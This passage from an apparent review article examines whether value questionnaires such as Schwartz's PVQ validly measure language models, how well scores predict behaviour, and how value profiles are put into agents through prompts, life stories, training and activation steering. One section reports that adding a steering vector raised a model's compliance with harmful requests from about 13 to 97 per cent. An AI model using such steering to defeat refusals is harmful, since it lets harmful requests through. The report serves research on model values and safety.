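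Ye and colleagues then compared how well the two schemes fit the scores, and neither fit well. On the comparative fit index, for which researchers usually want at least 0.90, their five factors reached 0.68, Schwartz's four higher-order values 0.56, and his ten values 0.23. On another common measure, where lower is better, the five factors did slightly worse (0.12, against 0.10 and 0.11). The comparison gave the five factors an advantage, because Ye and colleagues had derived them from half of the same data and dropped values that didn't clearly belong to a factor. A program assigned the 123 values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning, and any errors in that step would have lowered his scheme's fit.

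### What the population consists of

Schwartz's circle is based on surveys of an existing population of people, but it is less obvious what the equivalent population of models would be. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population in which each answer comes from a new member. Studies have treated models both ways.

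The 693 subjects in the study by Ye and colleagues differ largely because the researchers gave them different prompts. Of the 21 prompts, 20 are value anchors from Rozen and colleagues, reworded for an AI assistant. Nineteen of these cover Schwartz's values and one covers animal welfare. The remaining prompt describes a helpful assistant. A factor that sets adventure against safety is unsurprising, because the researchers instructed some subjects to favor one or the other. Rationality is more interesting because the researchers didn't prompt for it. Differences in rationality must come from the models themselves or from side effects of the prompts.

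The 33 models aren't independent either. Seven are versions of Qwen1.5, five are GPT models, five are Llama models and four are versions of Tulu 2, so four families account for 21 of them. All date from 2024 or earlier. A different selection might have produced different factors, and there is no agreed list of all models from which to draw a fair sample.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* uses yet another kind of population, ten answers from each model to the same prompt. Twelve models and 35 people from 22 countries ranked the same 140 moral statements. The people sorted the statements into nine columns, each with a fixed number of places, and the models gave a full ranking that a program converted into the same columns. The human sorts revealed three shared viewpoints, which the researchers called empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8), and liberty and accountability (5). The researchers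 built the human map from these viewpoints and each model's map from its ten answers.

On a scale where 1 means identical maps, the closest models at temperature 0 were GPT-5.1 at 0.372 and DeepSeek-V3 at 0.371. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same order every time but scored only 0.065. For two of the Qwen models, the order varied so little that the researchers couldn't draw a map.

These results are weak evidence that the models organise values differently from people. The human map shows how people differ from each other, while a model's map shows how its answers vary by chance when the prompt stays the same. A fair comparison would need either a human map based on one person sorting the statements ten times or a model map based on many personas.

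Comparing average rankings avoids this problem, but it also shows little agreement. Across the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the correlation between a model's average ranking and the closest human viewpoint had a median of 0.143 and a maximum of 0.332, far below the 0.8 that Rozen and colleagues often found for the 19 values. One reason may be that averaging several items for each value smooths out erratic answers, while ranking 140 single statements does not. The rankings also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rephrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, the new ranking correlated with the original at only 0.099 at temperature 0 and 0.302 at temperature 0.7, so the model can't agree closely with any fixed human viewpoint.

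The statements also cover Schwartz's values unevenly. Of the 140 statements, 42 cover concern for all people, and none cover stimulation, humility or power over resources. The study can therefore compare moral priorities, but it can't test Schwartz's full circle of values.

### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

A questionnaire can also fail because the model tends to agree with items regardless of their content, which is called agreement bias. Sühr and colleagues found that models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. Questionnaires can reveal this bias if some items are reversed, so that agreeing with them indicates less of the trait.

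Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait from the bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, let *f* be a respondent's average answer to the ordinary items and *r* the average answer to the reversed ones. Then

trait = 3 + (*f* − *r*)/2, and bias = (*f* + *r*)/2 − 3.

Suppose a person gives 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". This person scores 4 on neuroticism and has no bias. A model that gives 4 to both statements scores 3 on neuroticism, the midpoint, and has a bias of 1. If the questionnaire had contained only the first statement, both would have scored 4 on neuroticism.

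The formula can also be used to test a whole group. The correlation between *f* and *r* should be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with higher answers to the ordinary items should have lower answers to the reversed ones, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. For the five main personality traits, Meyer and colleagues found correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among 56 models. They estimate that bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people.

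If the models barely differ in the trait, even moderate differences in bias will account for most of the variation, so such a large share does not necessarily mean that every model is strongly biased. Five models did give the same number to every item, but the correlations remained positive without them. Among the 46 open models, the bias fell only slightly with size. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, though still more biased than people on some traits.

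Agreement bias is one way measurement invariance can fail. Sühr and colleagues write the requirement as *F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*), where *F* is the distribution of answers *x* among respondents with trait level *w* in group *v*. A person and a model who are equally extraverted should therefore be equally likely to agree that they are introverted. The requirement also assumes that both have the trait. When Sühr and colleagues gave three models 100 personas each, the items didn't fall into the five groups that psychologists find in people's answers, although GPT-4 partly separated ordinary from reversed items.

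None of these tests used value questionnaires, so the results may not carry over to them directly. Every portrait in the PVQ-RR describes something important to a person, so the questionnaire has no reversed items that could expose agreement bias. Centring removes a bias that adds the same amount to every answer, but it can't restore differences that are missing from the model's answers. When GPT-4 answered under various names at temperature 0.7, six values, including both parts of benevolence and both parts of self-direction, had the same average centred score of 0.65.

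Centring also does not remove a model's preference for socially desirable answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers shifted in the socially desirable direction by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items. In a value questionnaire, such a shift would probably raise scores for benevolence and lower scores for power. A model with this bias could reproduce the human ranking of values for reasons that have little to do with its own priorities.

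### Keeping or replacing the human categories

*Position* (2025) argues for replacing human tests with tests designed for AI. If measurement invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, if they have it at all. Either way, a familiar name such as "benevolence" leads readers to expect of a model what they would expect of a benevolent person. Human categories summarise the differences between people who have limited time, need one another and have lived different lives. The differences between models come from training data and prompts, and there is no particular reason why they should follow the same lines. The five factors that Ye and colleagues derived also identified the safer of two models more often than Schwartz's values did (87 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent for his four higher-order values and 74 per cent for his ten basic values),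 although the margins of error overlap.

However, researchers who simulate a village to study benevolence need the category to mean the same thing inside the simulation as outside it. A score for "self-competence" can't be compared with decades of human answers. Researchers may also have to derive categories from models again for each new generation, and they would first have to agree on which models and prompts to include.

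Defenders of the human categories can add that strict invariance is a very demanding standard. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, uses an index of emancipative values created by Welzel, who rejects strict invariance as a requirement. *GYROval* also cites an analysis by Sokolov in which only one part of that index, on attitudes such as the acceptance of abortion, was equivalent across countries. Schwartz's values also failed the scalar test across 49 groups. If such failures don't stop researchers from comparing people, they don't automatically rule out comparing people with models. But the personality tests failed at a more basic level than Schwartz's values, which kept much the same arrangement in most groups. On the personality tests, models often agreed with both of two opposite statements.

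The better choice of categories depends on whether the researcher wants to describe a model or give it a role. The evidence that human categories describe a model without a persona is weak, because the expected correlations mostly fail to appear and the ranking of values may reflect a preference for desirable answers. The categories work better as instructions. When Rozen and colleagues told a model to hold one value, its scores for the others usually changed as Schwartz's theory predicts, though similarity of meaning may explain some of the effect. A designer who tells R1 to value benevolence can therefore expect it to report caring more about universalism and less about power, without mentioning either in the prompt.

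## Whether questionnaire scores predict what a model does

An agent may report that it cares about others and still keep all its food. Social scientists call this mismatch between stated values and actions the value-action gap. The gap is common in people, so it is unreasonable to expect a model's questionnaire answers to match its behaviour perfectly.

### How well values predict behaviour in people

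In 2003, Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared people's value scores with how often they performed acts that express each value, as reported by themselves or by people who knew them well. Scores for tradition and stimulation were strongly related to the matching behaviour. Scores for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and those for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were weakly related.

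Bardi and Schwartz suspected that social norms partly explain why some values predict behaviour less well than others. Nearly everyone helps a friend who asks, including people who just want to avoid seeming rude, so helping reveals little about how much someone values benevolence. Few norms govern parachuting, so the people who do it are mostly those who value excitement. Circumstances also weaken the link between values and behaviour, since a person who loves adventure may have a small child to look after. Benevolence, which interests many designers of agent societies, is one of the poorer predictors of behaviour even in people.

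Results for personality scores are similar. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared people's questionnaire answers with their decisions in 11 short tasks, each designed to show one aspect of personality. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. These are probably higher than for a typical task, because the researchers revised or replaced tasks over three rounds and kept only those that correlated with the questionnaire. A questionnaire for models would therefore do well by human standards if its scores had a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 with single decisions.

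### Comparing questionnaires with likely replies

The most detailed test of value questionnaires in language models is *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, by Song, Choi and colleagues (2025). They gave eight open models the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ, then measured how likely each model was to give certain replies to ordinary requests.

The replies came from Value Portrait, a set of 520 pairs of a query and a reply. Its 104 queries are real messages to chatbots and requests for advice from Reddit and the newspaper column Dear Abby, and each has five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people filled in the 21-item PVQ and rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. Each reply received about 46 ratings. The researchers tagged a reply with a value if people's scores on that value had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their ratings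 of the reply, which produced 286 tags.

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives log *P*(*r* | *s*), the log-probability of the whole reply *r* to query *s*. The score for value *c* is

score(*c*) = average over queries *s* of [average of log *P*(*r* | *s*) over the replies *r* tagged with *c*].

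Suppose one query has two replies tagged with benevolence, with log-probabilities of −150 and −170, and another query has one such reply, with a log-probability of −140. The averages for the two queries are −160 and −140, so the model's benevolence score is the average of those, −150. If its power score is −180, benevolence ranks above power. The table compares these rankings of the ten values with the rankings from the questionnaires.

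| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | Replies and PVQ-40 | Replies and PVQ-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.85 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

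The two questionnaires agreed with each other far better than either agreed with the replies, partly because the shorter PVQ takes most of its portraits from the longer one. Questionnaire scores predicted the replies of Qwen 2.5 72B fairly well but didn't predict those of Qwen 3 30B at all. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than in the 40-item PVQ, and hedonism ranked lower. Most other values moved up in some models and down in others, so a standard correction wouldn't fix the questionnaire scores.

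Song and colleagues used the human data to test whether the replies were related to the questionnaire at all. They assigned the tags using four fifths of the participants and checked whether the questionnaire answers of the remaining fifth predicted their ratings. People gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own values, and the result was very unlikely to be due to chance. But the partial correlation was only 0.06, so the match explained less than half a per cent of the remaining variation in single ratings. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.31 for the models, which comes from rankings that average many replies.

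The human check also differed in that people rated the replies, whereas the researchers calculated how likely the models were to write them. A person might agree with a reply she would never have written, so asking the models to rate the replies too would have made the comparison closer.

### Why questionnaire answers are so consistent

Models tend to give similar answers to questionnaire items about the same value, and researchers have sometimes taken this as evidence of a stable disposition. In Song and colleagues' data, the value an item measures explained on average 53 per cent of the variation in a model's answers to the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), compared with 23 per cent expected by chance. In the models' replies, value explained about 4 per cent of the variation, the same as randomly assigned value tags would explain.

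Song and colleagues suggest that the models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and answer accordingly. When asked whether an item measured a given value, the models reached an average F1 score of 0.69 on the 40-item PVQ, but only 0.09 on Value Portrait, where the score covers values and personality traits together.

To test the explanation, the researchers rewrote the items to make the values less obvious. For example, the portrait of someone who wants to be rich became one of someone who wants their bank balance to grow every year and hopes to own a house, car and watch that most people can't afford. The share of variation explained by the value fell from 53 to 43 per cent, but it fell in only five of the eight models and the drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078). A similar change to a personality questionnaire had a larger and clearer effect, reducing the explained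 share from 49 to 24 per cent.

Rewriting also made the portraits narrower, which could explain some of the drop. One of the new tradition portraits describes a person who cooks their grandmother's dishes on the same dates every year. Someone who cares about tradition but can't cook might reject it, so people might also answer the new items less consistently. Song and colleagues didn't test the rewritten items on people, so we can't tell how much of the change is specific to models. However, the rewritten PVQ agreed somewhat better with the replies than the original did, at 0.42 compared with 0.31.

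Comparing models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, further supports the recognition account. In four pairs of models, tuning increased the share of variation explained by the value from 42 to 61 per cent on the original items, but left it at 45 per cent on the rewritten ones. Questionnaire scores for benevolence and universalism also rose by about one point each on the six-point scale. Across 12 comparisons covering benevolence, universalism and agreeableness, questionnaire scores rose in 11, while scores for the models' replies rose in seven and fell in five. Training may therefore teach models to endorse kindness when they recognise a question about it, without increasing kind replies as much in other contexts.

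### Personas that appear only in the questionnaire

Designers often give agents an age, a gender or political views and expect suitable values to follow. Song and colleagues tested this with eight one-line personas in seven of the models. For each persona, they compared the change in the model's value profile with the difference between the matching group and the average among 37,398 respondents to the European Social Survey. The table gives the cosine similarity between the change and the difference, which is 1 if they have the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

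| Persona | PVQ-40 | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20 to 39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Education below university | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

On the questionnaire, most personas changed the models' values in the same direction as in people, but the changes were more than three times as large on a scale that adjusts for the spread of each profile.

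In the replies, the similarities for opposite personas are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, such as −0.59 for men and 0.62 for women. Men and women together make up the whole survey sample, so if men differ from the average in one direction, women must differ in the other. The replies therefore shifted towards women's values whether the prompt told the model it was male or female. The figures for politics and education suggest the same thing, so giving the model a persona seems to have affected its replies more than which persona it was given.

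This doesn't quite show that the models can't act like an old or a right-wing person. All five replies to a query existed before the researchers added a persona, and perhaps none of them sounds like an 80-year-old. A model that imitated the persona well would then assign all five a low probability, and the differences between those probabilities might reflect style more than values.

### How far to trust the reply scores

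Using fixed replies avoids the errors that judges make when they label free text, but many of Value Portrait's tags may be wrong. With 46 raters, a correlation of 0.30 or more arises by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The 520 replies and ten values make 5,200 possible pairs, so about 110 tags would appear even if none of the replies had anything to do with values. Value Portrait has 286 tags, and the held-out participants confirm that some of them are real. But if a large minority arose by chance, the reply profiles are too noisy to agree closely with any questionnaire.

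Reply length also affects the scores, because each additional token lowers the total log-probability. For Qwen 2.5 72B, benevolence scored −161.8 and hedonism −204.9. If a typical token lowers the total by 2 points, hedonistic replies about 20 tokens longer than the benevolent ones would produce nearly all of this difference.

When Song and colleagues used the average per token instead of the sum, agreement with the 40-item PVQ fell from 0.31 to −0.04, and agreement with the 21-item version fell from 0.28 to −0.16. Reply length therefore affects the exact figures but not the main conclusion. Benevolence ranked first in the replies of seven models and second in the eighth, which fits the profile usually reported for language models. But adjusting for length also lowered a measure of agreement that gives the top values more weight, from 0.81 to 0.55. Benevolence may have ranked so high partly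 because the replies tagged with it were short.

The method requires the probability a model assigns to text it didn't write, which many companies don't make available to outsiders. All eight models tested are therefore open, and the results may not apply to the leading closed models.

### Other kinds of behaviour

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, used a more direct test. They asked each model how much it agreed with a value in the context of a given country and topic, then had it choose between two described actions, one in line with the value and one against it. Their set of about 14,800 actions covers 12 cultures and 11 topics. The choices often didn't match the stated values, and the size of the mismatch varied by model and scenario.

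Yang and colleagues object that such a test relies on machine-generated labels for the actions, without a check that people who hold a value choose the actions labeled with it. Choosing between two described actions is also similar to answering a questionnaire, so a mismatch with questionnaire scores may partly reflect how inconsistently models answer across question formats.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, looked at things that people actually ask chatbots to do. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and the five moral foundations, and compared the scores of 16 of them with three tasks:

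- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotypical words.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and the researchers compared how prosperous these neighbourhoods were.
- For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the relevant foundation.

The questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, the correlation between models' sexism and racism scores was 0.47. But the correlations between questionnaires and tasks were all weakly positive or negative. Models that seemed less racist on the questionnaire tended to recommend more unequal neighbourhoods. Questionnaire scores can therefore relate to each other as they do in people without predicting behaviour. The human-like circle of values that models produce when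 they answer the PVQ under different prompts may not predict behaviour either.

The racism result is more informative than the others because the models' recommendations clearly differed. On an index of economic opportunity, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users ranged from almost zero for Gemma 3 1B to 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Larger models mostly had larger gaps. A very small model may have treated users equally only because it had too little information about the neighbourhoods to match them to anyone.

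The sexism scores are harder to interpret. They ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75, and repeated runs of the same model varied enough to change its rank. The published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, also includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Two letters that differed only in name and pronouns would therefore appear sexist, because "her" replaces both "him" and "his" and so adds communal words to the woman's letter. With 16 models, a correlation also has to reach about 0.5 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Jung and colleagues have good evidence that the questionnaires failed to predict behavior on these tasks, but weaker evidence that the questionnaires predict the opposite of what a model will do.

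*ActTraitBench* measures behaviour through decisions. The model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains its choice. GPT-5.4 rates the number and explanation together. On a sample of 200 responses, 98.5 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. Yang and colleagues then square the difference between the questionnaire and behaviour scores for each of the five main personality traits and average the results. This average gap was 0.445 for people and ranged from 0.189 to 2.170 for 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eleven of the models had a larger gap than people did.

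Qwen3 1.7B had the smallest gap between self-description and behaviour, but that isn't necessarily a good sign, because it scored near the middle of the scale on most traits in both tests. The other models mostly described themselves more favourably than they acted. All 14 rated themselves as more conscientious than their behaviour showed, and 13 as less neurotic. The scoring may exaggerate this somewhat, because Yang and colleagues convert each behaviour rating into the average questionnaire score of people with a similar rank, and such averages are rarely extreme. GLM-5 rated its own conscientiousness at 4.97 out of 5, so it might have shown a gap however diligently it behaved.

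| Study | Behaviour | Models | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Probability of fixed replies | 8 | Whether one model's values have the same order in both tests |
| Shen and colleagues | Choice between two described actions | Several | Whether a choice matches the stated value |
| Jung and colleagues | Letters, recommendations and advice | 16 | Whether models have the same order in both tests |
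| Yang and colleagues | A number and a reason | 14 | How far apart the two scores are |

All four teams found that models' answers about themselves were a poor guide to their other output, but they judged this by different standards. If every model overstated its agreeableness by exactly one point, Yang and colleagues would find a large gap, while a comparison like Jung and colleagues' could find perfect agreement. Researchers therefore can't combine the four results into a single estimate of how well questionnaires work.

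### What a simulation needs from a questionnaire

A questionnaire can show whether a model understands a role, but the model may not act on that understanding when R1, the simulated villager, decides each day what to do with its food. A designer might object that these studies test the wrong thing, because R1 has to portray a benevolent person, not reveal the backbone model's own values. The persona results partly support this objection, since the models gave roughly suitable PVQ answers for young, old, left-wing and right-wing people.

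Yang and colleagues tested assigned roles by telling 14 models to score 4 (high) or 2 (low) on a trait. On average, the models' questionnaire answers missed these targets by 0.44 points and their behaviour missed by 0.59. A model that stayed at 3 regardless of the instruction would miss by a full point, so the behaviour seems to have followed the roles to some extent. In 12 of the 14 models, it followed them less closely than the answers did. Naming the trait may work better than giving an age or a gender and leaving the model to infer the values.

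The same team reduced the gap by having models answer three questions before each decision: what their traits are, which of them the situation involves, and how to act consistently with them. The average gap across 13 models fell from 1.130 to 0.892, although each model was run only once. In a separate comparison on seven models, the three questions reduced the gap by 0.416 and a reminder of the persona reduced it by 0.330, while general step-by-step reasoning slightly increased it. Models may therefore act out of character partly because they fail to identify that a decision involves the trait. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that models rarely identified the values in everyday replies.

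Another reply is that the behavioural tests are too narrow. Reference letters are only one place where sexism might appear, and even in people a single act is usually a weak sign of a general value. A questionnaire might predict a model's average behaviour over hundreds of varied tasks better than its behaviour on any one task. This is possible, but Song and colleagues averaged over many queries and found little agreement in most models. Anyone who relies on the questionnaire would still need to show which behaviour it predicts.

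For an agent society, the most useful evidence would come from agents that share a backbone model but have different value profiles. If agents with higher benevolence scores also gave away more food, the questionnaire would be informative for that simulation, even if it predicted little about reference letters. None of the four studies tested this, but a designer easily could, because the program records every gift. Portraits that describe what a person does without naming the value would also help, because an agent whose prompt contains the word "caring" could no longer score well just by recognising that word in the questionnaire.

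## How a value profile is put into an agent

To test whether benevolent agents give away more food, a designer first has to make some agents more benevolent than others. A value profile is a list of numbers, and a language model has no setting for benevolence, so designers convert the profile into something that affects the model's output. Each conversion loses part of the profile and usually adds something that wasn't in it.

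| Method | What the profile becomes | What changes | Typical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value prompt | Words or numbers in the prompt | The text the model reads | A questionnaire |
| Life story | Events and opinions | The text the model reads | A real person's other survey answers |
| Training | Labels on example texts | The model's weights | Questionnaires and described situations |
| Activation steering | A direction and a strength for each value | The model's internal state while it writes | Questionnaires, dilemmas and games |
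| Separate component | An input to a program that compares actions | Which proposed action the agent takes | Records of what people did |

### Naming the values in a prompt

The simplest method is a value prompt, which tells the model which values to prioritise without changing its weights. The prompt can name a single value, as Rozen and colleagues' anchors do, or describe a whole profile. *From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses a whole-profile prompt that asks the model to play a person, defines Schwartz's ten values, and gives the person's score on each from 1 to 6.

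Suppose that R1 should score 5.2 on security, 1.8 on stimulation and 3.5 on everything else. Under a prompt of this kind, R1 receives something like the following (an invented, shortened version):

> Play a person with these values, scored from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Security, meaning safety and stability for society, your relationships and yourself, scores 5.2. Stimulation, meaning excitement, novelty and challenge, scores 1.8. All other values score 3.5.

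The prompt gives the model exact scores but no explanation of how someone with a 5.2 behaves differently from someone with a 4.5. To check the result, Kang and colleagues gave the model the PVQ, converted the assigned and measured scores to a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the squared differences. The error was 0.189 for LLaMA-7B, a small open model, and 0.146 for the May 2023 version of ChatGPT. Even ChatGPT was typically off by about 1.9 points on the original six-point scale (the square root of its error, converted back). Without the definitions, LLaMA-7B did slightly worse on the questionnaire (0.196) and much worse at predicting opinions on social and political questions (0.221, against 0.137 with definitions).

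Newer models follow instructions better, but they may still make little use of the numbers in a value profile. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play an IT worker after a tiring day. The prompt set self-direction at 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1, and varied hedonism from 0.2 to 0.6. The worker could go to the gym, eat, sleep or meet friends at a bar. GPT-4o chose the gym almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and still chose it 93 per cent of the time at 0.6.

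The researchers call this rigid, but they have no human answers for the scene, and self-direction remained the higher value throughout. A bigger concern is that the model may have misunderstood self-direction, which means independent thought and action and doesn't favour exercise over sleep. In the published example, GPT-4o justified going to the gym as a way to regain a sense of control, which is closer to self-discipline.

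### Writing a life story

A designer can also leave the values unnamed and describe a life that implies them. R1 might then receive this invented story instead:

> The mill closed when you were twelve, and your family lived on its savings for two years. You have worked in the same storehouse since you were twenty. You keep a month's grain in the cellar and check the door twice at night. When your brother asked you to cross the mountains with him, you refused the same evening.

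The story gives the model examples of how R1 acts, which the numbers don't. But it omits the exact scores and the eight values at 3.5, and a reader could take the long service in one storehouse as a sign of conformity or tradition. It also adds a brother and a period of poverty that aren't in the profile, and either could influence R1's decisions about food.

*ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts with a real person's answers to the World Values Survey instead of inventing a life from a few scores.

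1. They divide the person's 290 answers into 232 for the story and 58 for testing.
2. A language model groups the 232 answers by topic and rewrites them as a continuous story addressed to "you", with instructions to keep every specific answer and number.
3. Given a new survey question, three separate prompts read the story with attention to beliefs and reasoning, to emotions and motives, and to habits and circumstances. Each produces an answer and an explanation.
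4. A final prompt compares the explanations and settles on one answer.

The test compares this answer with the person's real one. For 100 people and four models, ValueSim was right 41 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 47 per cent when the model saw only the three most relevant survey answers. Random guessing would have been right 19 per cent of the time.

The story seems to have contributed less than the three prompts that interpret it. When Du and colleagues replaced the story with the raw answers, the average error rose by 0.002 to 0.040, depending on the model. When they kept the story but removed the three prompts, it rose by 0.012 to 0.088. A designer who adopts only the life story may therefore get much less of the benefit. The test questions also come from the same survey as the story, so the results show how well ValueSim reconstructs someone's opinions but don't show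 how an agent with that story would act. *ExpertIVS* (2026) uses the same survey but produces a structured profile, with 14 language-model "experts" each summarising one area of a person's values.

### Training on value-laden text

Kang and colleagues' Value Injection Method also changed the model's weights. They trained LLaMA-7B on two tasks, using arguments on public issues that other researchers had labelled with the values each argument expresses.

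In the first task, the model learns which arguments the person would make. The program finds the person's lowest score among the values that an argument expresses. If that score is 3 or higher, the model learns to write "I would say" before the argument, and otherwise "I would not say". R1 would therefore support a stricter night watch on grounds of safety, but reject an argument that appeals to both safety and adventure, because R1 scores only 1.8 on stimulation. The rule tests only whether a score is at least 3, so R1's 5.2 for security has the same effect as its 3.5 for benevolence.

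The other task keeps more of the profile. The model reads an argument and rates, on the PVQ's six-point scale, how well it describes "you". A score of 5.2 becomes a 5 in 80 per cent of the training examples and a 6 in the other 20 per cent, so the average is still 5.2.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on 128 profiles from the European Social Survey: 100 averages of clusters of similar respondents and 28 country averages. They trained a separate version of the model for each profile, which would be cumbersome for a simulated village where every agent has a different one.

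| Error (lower is better) | Prompt with definitions | First task only | Second task only | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ | 0.189 | 0.182 | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| Everyday situations | 0.073 | 0.137 | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| Opinions | 0.137 | 0.174 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

Most of the improvement on the questionnaire came from the task that uses the questionnaire's own answer scale. In everyday situations, where the model said whether it would act as described, training was barely better than the prompt.

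The test of everyday situations is also weak, because it is based on an assumption about how people behave and not on a record of what they did. The assumption is that someone with a security score of 5.2, or 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, makes the security-minded choice in 84 per cent of cases. For each value, half of the 50 situations express it and half oppose it, so a model that always agreed would make the choice that fits the value exactly half the time. For any score between about 2.2 and 4.8, that model would have a smaller error than the trained model's average of 0.071.

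### Shifting the model's internal state

As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the activations while the model writes, without changing the weights or the prompt.

Researchers have found vectors for values in two ways. Some compared responses written under value prompts, while Jin and colleagues (2025) used no such prompts. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) used both methods with the same models and questions. They call the results prompted and intrinsic values, respectively.

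1. They collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots, all relevant to Schwartz's values.
2. The model answered them without a value instruction, for the intrinsic condition, and with one of 500 value prompts, for the prompted condition.
3. GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses in each condition by whether they expressed the value.
4. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over every response and then over each group. The value vector **v** is the average for responses that express the value minus the average for those that don't.
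5. To steer the model, they replaced the activations **a** with **a** + *α***v** at every position in the text, where *α* sets the strength.

To use this method, a designer would have to convert R1's profile into up to ten strengths, but Han and colleagues don't provide a formula for converting a 5.2 into a strength *α*. They steered one value at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B, they chose a strength of 4 so that the model would lose fewer than five points on a general-knowledge test. Scores on the questionnaire rose roughly in proportion to the strength, so a designer could find the right setting for a single value by trial and error.

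On the English PVQ, the intrinsic vectors raised the target value's score by an average of 1.86 points, or 37 per cent of the scale's range, and the prompted vectors raised it by 2.44 points, or 49 per cent. When the model answered the same items in its own words and GPT-4o rated the answers from 0 to 10, the increases were only 1.03 and 1.12 points, or about a tenth of the range. A questionnaire with fixed answers would therefore have exaggerated how much steering changed the model's writing.

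Han and colleagues also tested steering on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games. Steering towards power made the model seek power and break ethical rules more often, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. For agent designers, these results are better evidence than PVQ responses because the model had to choose actions.

### What intrinsic and prompted values share

For each value, the intrinsic and prompted vectors point partly in the same direction. Han and colleagues split them along two perpendicular axes. The shared axis captures as much of both vectors as one line can, and the second captures how they differ. For two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity *c*, the shared axis accounts for (1 + *c*)/2 of their combined squared length, which would be 80 per cent if *c* were 0.6.

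The ten shared axes recover much of the Schwartz circle. In Qwen2.5-7B, two principal components explain 72.5 per cent of the variance among them. Ten points spread evenly in all directions would give about 22 per cent (2/9), so the axes lie fairly close to a plane. Their positions also matched the theory, which a flat arrangement need not do. The *R*² was about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four higher-order values, and the match for all ten was weaker but statistically significant. The axes that capture the differences didn't form a circle.

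This is stronger evidence than a circle in questionnaire answers, because the vectors come from responses to ordinary messages. But similarity of meaning could still explain the result, because responses about safety and about obeying rules use related ideas.

The parts that differ affect how the model writes and how readily it follows instructions. Intrinsic steering produced more varied text than prompted steering. For achievement, its frequent words included "work" and "project", while prompted steering favoured "achievement" and "goals". An agent with a value prompt may therefore talk about its value more than a person who holds it would.

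Han and colleagues then subtracted each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted vector. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476, so part of what a value prompt adds is the same whichever value it names. They suspected that this common part makes the model more compliant, and tested this on harmful requests paired with a prompt encouraging the model to answer. Adding the average difference to Llama 3.1 8B raised the success rate of these requests from 13.3 to 97.2 per cent on one benchmark and from 23.8 to 90.4 per cent on another. It also made models better at following some harmless instructions, such as to use a given gender in a translation.

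An ordinary value prompt may have a smaller effect, because the researchers chose how strongly to steer the model. But the result suggests another explanation for generosity in a simulated village. If R1 gives a neighbour food after a benevolence prompt, it may be partly because the prompt made the model more likely to do what it is asked.

### Choosing an action with a separate component

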